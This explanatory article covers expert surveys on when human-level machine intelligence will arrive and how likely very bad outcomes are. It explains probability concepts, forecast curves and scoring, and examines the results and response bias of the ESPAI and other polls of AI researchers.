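# Expert Surveys on Human-Level Machine Intelligence and the Reading of Very Uncertain Probabilities

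## What the surveys ask and what a stated probability means

Expert surveys on human-level machine intelligence are polls of people who know artificial intelligence, most of them researchers. Respondents estimate, in years and percentages, when machines will be able to do everything, or nearly everything, that human workers do, and how likely the consequences are to be very good or very bad. To interpret these estimates, a reader has to know which event the question named and what a percentage can mean for something that has never happened.

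AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked AI researchers about the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI): "How many years until you expect: a 10% probability of HLMI existing?" It then asked the same question for 50% and 90%. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, gave AI researchers nearly the same questionnaire in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The series is called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI).

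### HLMI, FAOL and AGI

Before answering, respondents read that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes jobs where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Another instruction was to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so machines that nobody has adopted yet would still qualify. Respondents also had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt scientific work in the meantime.

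Other respondents were asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do each one better and more cheaply than people. Before giving a date for FAOL, they estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automatable, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last. They were not told to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

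In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out that an occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every job, or be close to it. Respondents nonetheless put FAOL many decades after HLMI.

Other surveys have used the name HLMI for easier targets. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) asked about machines that can do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now. Earlier, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Machines could meet that target while falling short of the best workers and being unable to do many professions.

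The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is looser still, and each forecaster has to define it. The most exact recent definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, forecasters with strong track records and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially sold system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labor. (A footnote to the same article sets a higher bar, "the top human performance".) Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters, used a conversation test in which the system is compared with a top-5% person who can consult experts, and must pass for human when questioned by judges trying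 to unmask it. The forecasting company FutureSearch requires only that machines could do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people.

An AI system that could replace every office worker but no plumbers might count as AGI under the LEAP and FutureSearch definitions, but it would not qualify as HLMI or FAOL. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the AGI question on the forecasting website Metaculus is too strict because it includes robotics, and also too lax because a system could satisfy it without being able to carry out long projects or do most remote jobs.

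*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the first existence of a capability from its use in products and from its effects on the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor before 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages. The paper itself blurs these stages when it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, since the FAOL question included the same instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

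### Credence and frequency

Some probabilities report a frequency, which is the share of many similar cases in which something happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a radium atom, which has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. Physicists can check that number by counting how many atoms decay in a year, which should be about 4,000 out of ten million.

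Human-level AI will arrive at most once, so forecasters have no past arrivals to count. They could count comparable cases instead, perhaps earlier inventions that experts expected within a generation, but the frequency would depend on which inventions they chose as comparable. This is known as the reference class problem, and it also occurs in medical statistics. Understanding Uncertainty's *The frequency interpretation* explains that a statistician who takes every relevant fact about a patient into account may end up with a group of one, for which the frequency is undefined.

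A researcher who answers "50% within 20 years" is stating a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. In betting terms, someone with a credence of 25% in an event should think 25 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. Two researchers can hold different credences without either having made a measurement error. But each researcher's credences must be consistent with one another, so someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years must also give it a 50% chance of not arriving in that time.

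In *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods, lead author Grace argues that such numbers are worth collecting because policy already rests on guesses about the future, mostly unstated ones. Where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people will often be better than those of whoever is deciding. Grace still calls the survey's numbers rough estimates.

### A forecast of timing is a curve

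Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. These figures are cumulative, so the 50% includes the 10% for the first decade. By subtraction, she assigns 10% to the first decade, 40% to the second, 40% to the next 30 years, and 10% to HLMI arriving later or never.

Ruth's answers are three points on a rising curve of probability against time, and joining them with straight lines gives values for the years between. She would put the chance of HLMI at about 30% within 15 years and 70% within 35. Her curve crosses 25% shortly before year 14 and 75% shortly before year 39, so she gives even odds that HLMI arrives between those dates. A report that Ruth "expects HLMI in 20 years" would leave out all of this. If 20 years pass without HLMI, half of her probability is gone, and 40 of the remaining 50 points fall in the next 30 years, so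 her chance for that period should then be 80%, unless she has learned something else.

A cumulative probability curve can flatten but cannot fall, because whatever has arrived within 10 years has also arrived within 20. Grace and colleagues excluded answers from 206 people in the 2023 survey whose probabilities fell as the number of years increased.

The gaps can also be filled with a smooth curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, then took the mean of all the curves. The survey's headline year is when this mean curve reaches 50%. The respondents never saw a curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that a gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but not three. A gamma curve through Ruth's first two points would reach 90% after about 35 years, whereas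 she said 50 years.

Ruth answered in the fixed-probabilities format, in which the pollster names the probabilities and the respondent supplies the years. The other half of the ESPAI respondents got the fixed-years format: "How likely is it that HLMI exists: in 10 years?", and then in 20 and in 40. Reading from her straight lines, Ruth would have answered 10%, 50% and about 77%. A perfectly consistent person would give points on the same curve in either format, but in practice the fixed-years format produces later dates. For FAOL, the last of the fixed years is 50 instead of 40. This difference began as a mistake in an early survey, and AI Impacts has kept it so that results can be compared.

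Some forecasts of timing are conditional, which means that they hold only if something else is true. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists in April and May 2026 how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The next question was when, supposing that this happens, and here the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the chance without the "supposing", one multiplies by 0.8:

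- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The chance therefore reaches 50% sometime in the later 2050s, not in 2050. This is approximate, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of each expert's own product. But quoting 2050 without its condition overstates the panel's confidence.

### Summing up and scoring forecasts

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. The two can differ enormously when the answers are numbers of years. Adamczewski lists the raw answers from the 2023 survey on how many years it would take for HLMI to become 90% likely. The median was 50 years, and the mean was about 457,000. The survey team had recorded "never" as 100 million years. Roughly 860 people saw this format, so four answers of "never" would be enough to produce a mean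 of that size, while barely affecting the median. Probabilities can't produce such an extreme mean because they stop at 100%, but a minority of high answers will still pull the mean above the median.

Neither summary shows whether the forecasters are any good, because that requires comparing their forecasts with outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Frequency can therefore be used to check a forecaster's whole record of credences.

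Calibration alone is a weak test. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The usual measure of accuracy goes back to Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing about a trade that had argued for more than half a century over how to grade its forecasts. For yes-or-no events, the Brier score now in common use is

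Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Say a forecaster gives rain 80% on Monday and 30% on Tuesday, and it rains on Monday only. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09, and the score is their average, 0.065. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. The umbrella-useless forecaster gets 0.21.

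The score squares the error so that a forecaster's best strategy is to report what they believe. If someone's real credence is q and they state a probability of p, they should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on what they state, and it is zero when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 10% but states 0% to sound decisive should therefore expect a worse score.

The calibration of HLMI forecasts is hard to judge because there are too few outcomes to check them against. Sarma and colleagues observe that experts, whatever they know about AI systems, have no track record in predicting AGI. Even when HLMI arrives, that single outcome will be weak evidence about whose earlier probabilities were right. Experts' calibration therefore has to be judged on other questions, such as nearer milestones, and it may not carry over to HLMI.

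### From arrival to overall risk

Survey questions cover three probabilities that readers often mix up. The first is the chance that human-level AI arrives by some date, which is what Ruth's curve describes. The second is a conditional probability, the chance of a very bad outcome if human-level AI does arrive. On this question, ESPAI respondents read "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist" and then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The third is the overall chance of a very bad outcome, which doesn't assume that human-level AI arrives. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) includes a question of this kind, on the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. One version adds a limit of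 100 years.

Multiplication connects them:

P(arrival by the date, and a very bad outcome) = P(arrival by the date) × P(very bad outcome, given that arrival)

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance of a very bad outcome if HLMI arrives, whenever that is.

| Period | HLMI arrives | Very bad outcome if it arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Within 20 years | 50% | 10% | 5% |
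| Within 50 years | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Only the arrival has to fall within the period; the harm could come later. Ruth's conditional and combined figures are similar over 50 years, but over 10 years the conditional figure is ten times as large.

The figures in the middle column can differ. Someone who fears a hurried arrival might say 20% if HLMI comes within 10 years and 5% if it comes in the following 40. With Ruth's dates, this gives 10% × 20% plus 80% × 5%, or 6%. The overall chance must also include harm from AI that never reaches HLMI, which the phrase "future AI advances" covers. If Ruth gives such harm a 2% chance in the one case in ten where HLMI has not arrived within 50 years, her 9% becomes 9.2%.

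An overall probability still leaves open how much the danger should count in a decision, because that depends on how bad the outcome would be. The standard way to combine the two is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

Expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A house with a 2% chance each year of a flood that does $50,000 of damage has an expected loss of $1,000 a year. By this measure, a barrier that costs $800 a year and reliably keeps the water out is worth buying, even though most years will have no flood.

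## Polls of AI researchers on when human-level AI will arrive

Expected-value calculations about human-level AI need probabilities, and many of the most quoted ones come from polls of AI researchers, which go back to 1972. Early pollsters questioned a few dozen people, often attendees of a particular conference. Since 2016, the main surveys have gone to a clearly defined group: researchers who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues.

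### Polls from 1972 to 2013

In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and he reported the results in 1973. He asked how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists five points from his graph: 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These figures add up to only 62%, and nobody has explained the rest. Michie also left no account of how he chose the participants. The poll is of historical interest but can't support a comparison with later ones.

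In 2006, a conference at Dartmouth College marked 50 years since the meeting there that founded the field. It polled its audience, which included the surviving participants of 1956, graduate students and a few theoreticians. One question asked when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a demanding target, since a machine could do every job in the economy without doing so.

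Three years later Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel polled 21 people at a conference on AGI and got much earlier dates. The respondents gave even odds that a machine would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test (hold a conversation that people can't tell from a human's) by 2040, and do Nobel-level research by 2045. The questions and the audience both differed from Dartmouth's. Most people who attend AGI conferences have already decided that general machine intelligence is worth working on now. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 attendees of another specialist conference about "human-level machine intelligence", and the median answer for even odds was 2050.

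Müller and Bostrom wanted a broader sample, so between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups and received 170 replies. They asked about the easier version of HLMI, a machine that matches a typical person in most professions. They chose a new term because "singularity," "artificial general intelligence" and similar terms were already associated with particular camps. They later thought they should have said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people hold.

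Respondents picked the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist, assuming that science suffered no major disruption. They could choose any year up to 5000, or tick "never".

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
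| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People usually quote the poll's median dates as a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Participants in the AGI conferences, who gave 72 of the 170 replies, strongly influenced the overall median of 2040 for a 50% chance. The most-cited authors, probably the group in the poll closest to a cross-section of leading technical researchers, gave a median of 2050 for the same odds, but only 29 of them answered.

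The 2075 figure also makes the respondents look more confident than they were. For the 90% question, 28 people (16.5%) ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom excluded those answers from the medians. Counting them as later than any year on the list would have pushed the median beyond 2075.

### Surveys of published authors, 2016 to 2022

AI Impacts ran the first ESPAI in 2016, surveying researchers with papers at two major machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Respondents put even odds on HLMI by 2061 and on FAOL by 2136. The HLMI date is about two decades later than the one Müller and Bostrom found, but ESPAI's target was much harder, so the difference is not evidence that researchers had become more doubtful in between.

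Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed the same kind of researcher in 2019. They invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 took part. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of their somewhat easier version of HLMI by 2060.

Unlike the other polls, Zhang and colleagues' study also surveyed some of the same people twice, asking 49 respondents to the 2016 survey again three years later. Most comparisons over time are between different groups of people, so a change in the average could come from a change in who replied. The year by which the 49 researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, a shift of that size could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that these researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner.

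The second ESPAI ran from June to August 2022 and had 738 respondents. The team contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, because another survey was using the other half. Respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2060, one year earlier than in the 2016 survey. The expected wait had shortened by seven years, but six of those were the time between the surveys. The date for even odds of FAOL moved later, to 2164.

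### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale. It wrote to everyone it could find an address for who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Most machine-learning research appears at conferences. AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 people, and 2,778 responded.

Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. Software assigned most questions at random, so the team could ask about many subjects while keeping the survey to about 15 minutes. The HLMI analysis uses answers from 1,714 people, and the FAOL analysis uses answers from 774. Random assignment also makes the groups comparable, so the FAOL date can't be later because more skeptical researchers chose that question.

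Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability for every milestone they were asked about, half of the sample in the fixed-probabilities format and half in the fixed-years format. Grace and colleagues combined both halves, using the averaged curves described earlier, and found these dates:

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | not given here | 2061 | 2136 |
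| ESPAI 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 14 months before the 2023 survey, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. The equivalent date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 respondents also gave FAOL a 10% chance of arriving by 2037. The 50% dates for the two milestones were still about 70 years apart, and much of that gap may be due to the wording of the questions.

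The shift could reflect a real change in researchers' opinions, or it could have another cause, such as luck in who answered. Grace and colleagues tested for luck among the respondents who had been given fixed probabilities, trimming extreme answers before comparing averages. If opinion had stayed the same, a difference as large as the one they found would turn up by chance about once in 10,000 tries for HLMI and about once in 200 for FAOL.

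Another possible cause of the shift is that the survey went from two venues to six. But 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their views closely resembled those of the full sample. The shift also appears among the half of respondents who were asked for probabilities at fixed years, a format that tends to produce later dates. They put even odds 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022. So there is good evidence that opinion really changed.

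The cause of the change in forecasts between the two surveys is hard to establish. In that period OpenAI released ChatGPT, two open letters about the dangers of AI collected many signatures, and governments began to discuss regulation. Grace and colleagues mention these events as background, but they could not separate the effect of better AI systems from the effect of greater public attention.

#### Nearer milestones

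The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent considered four tasks, which gave around 250 estimates per task. The combined forecast gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. These included building a payment website from scratch, folding laundry as well as a shop employee, and producing a song that experienced listeners couldn't distinguish from a new Taylor Swift song.

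Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less than those for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 came forward and 11 went back, and the average change was one year. Part of the difference is that a task expected in eight years can't come forward by thirteen. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, respondents in 2023 gave 15 a later date than the 2016 respondents had, even though they expected HLMI, which would be able to do all of these tasks, sooner.

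A third estimate comes from asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Someone who has spent ten years in computer vision and thinks the field has covered 40% of the distance would, at the same speed, need another fifteen. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL. These projections don't account for acceleration, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said it had been faster in the first.

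The agreement between 19 and 24 years is mildly reassuring, but the two figures are not independent checks, since the same researchers supplied both.

Respondents also estimated how soon after HLMI machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom had asked a similar question a decade earlier and got medians of 10% and 75%. In both polls, most researchers expected machines to take years or decades to go from matching people to far surpassing them.

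### How far individual researchers disagree

A date such as 2047 comes from averaging respondents' forecast curves, so it may not be close to what most of them believed. When Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of individual forecasts, the curves spread across the whole chart. Some rose almost to certainty within a few years, while others were still close to zero at the end of the century.

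The same chart shows the 95% confidence interval as a narrow band around the average, and the band is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. Grace and colleagues explain that it shrank because more people answered, and they warn against reading it as a sign that researchers had come to agree. The band shows how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion, so it would keep shrinking as the sample grew even if no two respondents agreed.

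The arithmetic is easiest to see for a plain average. Its uncertainty, known as the standard error, is

standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers spread out, and n is the number of answers. In the 2012–13 poll, 163 people named a year for even odds of HLMI. The mean was 2081 and the standard deviation was 153 years. Dividing 153 by the square root of 163 gives a standard error of 12 years, so the 95% confidence interval runs about 24 years either side of the mean, from 2057 to 2105. With a hundred times as many respondents and the same spread of opinion, it would run only 2.4 years either side. The typical distance between one researcher and another would be as large as before.

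An averaged curve also doesn't show how much the respondents disagree. The average is 10% if 100 researchers each give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, but it is also 10% if ten of them are certain it will arrive by then and the other ninety are certain it won't. The real respondents fall somewhere between these extremes, and we can only tell where from their individual answers.

Some of the disagreement is related to where respondents studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than everyone else, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys found a difference in the same direction. Forecasts did not differ significantly by years in the field or number of citations. That comparison is weak because each group had only about 35 to 65 people, but it gives no evidence that the most experienced researchers, as a group, expect a different date.

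### Polls since 2023

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. Grace described them as "coming soon" in the FAQ on the survey's methods. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon". In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues were still citing 2047 as the year by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving.

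The largest published poll of researchers on when human-level AI will arrive comes from October 2023. Since then, AI models have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved long-open problems in mathematics. Solving such a problem was one of the 39 tasks in the survey. Quoting 2047 as researchers' current view assumes that none of this changed their minds, which is hard to believe given how much their forecasts shifted between 2022 and 2023.

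Newer polls have mostly asked about things other than arrival dates. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports on a survey from June and July 2024 with 4,260 usable responses, about 50% more than ESPAI 2023. The team, at University College London, surveyed researchers who had AI papers on a public repository. Asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The questionnaire did not define AGI or set a deadline, so a researcher who expects it in 2035 and one who expects it in 2300 could both have agreed.

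O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately did not ask for dates. They argue that asking researchers for predictions treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides the uncertainty and variety normal in science. This is a fair criticism of headlines like "experts say 2047", but it is less convincing about ESPAI itself, where each person stated three probabilities and could spread them over centuries. An agree-or-disagree question records less of a person's uncertainty than ESPAI's format does.

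The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, and 23% chose pursuing AGI directly.

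The 76% is compatible with ESPAI's 2047 and need not mean that the field has turned skeptical. A researcher may think that larger versions of today's systems will fall short and also expect someone to invent what is missing within twenty years. Responses also depend on what respondents count as a current approach. Methods change quickly, so a respondent who doubted current approaches could later say, without contradiction, that AGI had come from something new.

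The most recent poll concerns policy. More than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026).

### Why a bigger poll would not settle the date

The repeated surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe, whether or not their forecasts are right, because the questions and the population (people who publish at leading machine-learning venues) stayed nearly the same. The expected arrival of HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved much earlier by late 2023. Individual researchers continued to disagree by decades.

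The accuracy of the average forecast depends on whether individual errors cancel out. Grace and colleagues point out that in other settings the average of many poor guesses has been fairly accurate. This happens when the errors are largely independent, as when a crowd guesses an animal's weight and the high guesses offset the low ones. AI researchers, however, read the same papers, use the same systems and follow the same news, so they may make the same errors. If they all overrate or underrate some obstacle, surveying more of them will not remove the mistake from the average.

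The 2022 survey suggests how large such a shared error could be. Its respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, and little more than a year later a similar group gave the same odds for 2047. The change doesn't prove that the first forecast was unreasonable, since people should revise a forecast when they learn something. But a larger sample in 2022 would not have revealed what researchers were about to learn. Even if everyone who published at the six venues had responded, which would have eliminated sampling error, the date could still have been wrong by decades.

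## What researchers say about very bad outcomes, and who answered

The surveys that asked AI researchers when human-level AI would arrive also asked how well it would turn out. The most quoted result, from ESPAI 2023, is a median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or something about as bad. The thousands of individual answers varied widely. 15% of the invited researchers took part, and critics suspect that the rest are less worried.

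### The long-run effect of HLMI

In 2023 nearly all ESPAI respondents answered the question about HLMI's impact on humanity "in the long run", which told them to assume that HLMI would exist. AI Impacts published how 2,704 of them divided 100% among the five outcomes:

| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as a rapid rise in human flourishing | 10% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
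| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

The means add up to 100% because each respondent's answers did. The medians add up to only 75%, so no respondent could have given that set of numbers.

Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. Among the pessimists, 59% put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 5% or more.

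The median can also stay the same when opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. In 2023, 58% of respondents answered 5% or more and 38% answered 10% or more, so a fifth gave a figure from 5% to just under 10%. The median falls within that group, and would leave it only if many people changed their answers. By contrast, the median for the extremely good outcome was 20% in 2016 and has been 10% since.

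### Extinction or severe disempowerment

AI Impacts also asked respondents one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random. Each began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the rest of the wording varied.

| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
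| "future AI advances causing" the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances causing" it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it should not be rated as more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. But respondents gave it a median of 10%, compared with 5% for AI advances in general. The medians exaggerate this inconsistency, because the shares who answered 10% or more were much closer, at 51% for loss of control and 47% for AI advances in general. All three means are well above the 9% from the question about HLMI, perhaps because respondents there had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

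The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers events as different as an engineered disease killing everyone and people living on, perhaps comfortably, in a world that machines run and people can never take back. Grace explains that the team wanted to include any scenario that would effectively end humanity, even if people survived. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, but she suspects it is a small part because some respondents wrote in other dangers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines in early January 2024 to the effect that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, although respondents weren't asked for the probability of extinction alone.

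The respondents' other answers were also mixed. Grace and colleagues showed some of them an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable AI will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Of those, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but on the whole the group thought it no more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Although 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, 55% thought that other people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

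They were also divided on how fast AI should progress. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower than the current rate, 27% chose the current rate and 38% chose faster. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ too much to measure a change, but the later result suggests that the field is no longer evenly split.

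### Other polls about harm

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors at two of the same conferences. According to Grace and colleagues, the median probability was 2% for an extremely bad outcome and 20% for an extremely good one. ESPAI's median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% both three years earlier and three years later, so the 2% is unlikely to be part of a trend. Zhang and colleagues asked about a somewhat easier version of HLMI, which may have seemed less dangerous. About 20% of the people they invited responded, a slightly higher rate than ESPAI's.

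In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could this century cause a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 36% agreed. This figure isn't comparable to the 38% to 51% of ESPAI respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction-level outcomes, because a nuclear war could kill billions and still leave survivors to rebuild. "Plausible" also has no agreed threshold, so two researchers who both put the chance at 3% might answer differently. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population answered.

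Polls with vaguer questions tend to find that researchers are optimistic. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about the outcome of AI, and 17% were pessimistic. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Bao and colleagues measured perceived risks and benefits separately. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. A single scale from optimism to pessimism would have missed this combination, which fits the ESPAI respondents who gave weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

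### Did worried researchers answer more often?

AI Impacts found 18,459 working email addresses for the 2023 survey, and 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question. That response rate isn't unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. But a normal rate doesn't make the answers representative. If people who worry about AI are more willing to take a survey about it, the results will overstate how worried the field is, even if many people reply.

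Some of the researchers Scientific American interviewed thought something like this had happened. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined the invitation. He felt that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and he objected to having to assume that HLMI would be built. That assumption applies to the question about HLMI's long-run effect, but not to the three about extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she ignores most emails from strangers. She guessed that the people who reply get less email or are "keen to have their voices heard", and so are mostly junior. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

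Other critics objected to the survey's content. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. According to the article, AI Impacts has also received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to human survival. Grace replies that funding for this work is easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents $50 each to reduce the bias that critics allege.

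A little arithmetic shows how much bias it would take to matter. Suppose that researchers who give a high probability are k times as likely to reply as everyone else. If they make up a share s of the respondents, their share of the whole field is

true share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

Applied to the question about HLMI's long-run effect, this gives:

| How much likelier the worried are to reply | Share giving 5% or more | Share giving 10% or more |
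|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 29% |
| 2 times | 41% | 23% |
| 3 times | 31% | 17% |

The median is fairly sensitive to who replied, and would drop below 5% if worried researchers were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as others. The finding that many researchers see a serious risk is less sensitive. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, one in six researchers would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

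Other groups did differ in how well they were represented, by a factor of around 1.5. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invitees in general, so Mitchell was right that senior people were underrepresented. This made little difference to the result: 59% of these well-cited authors gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was 48% among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

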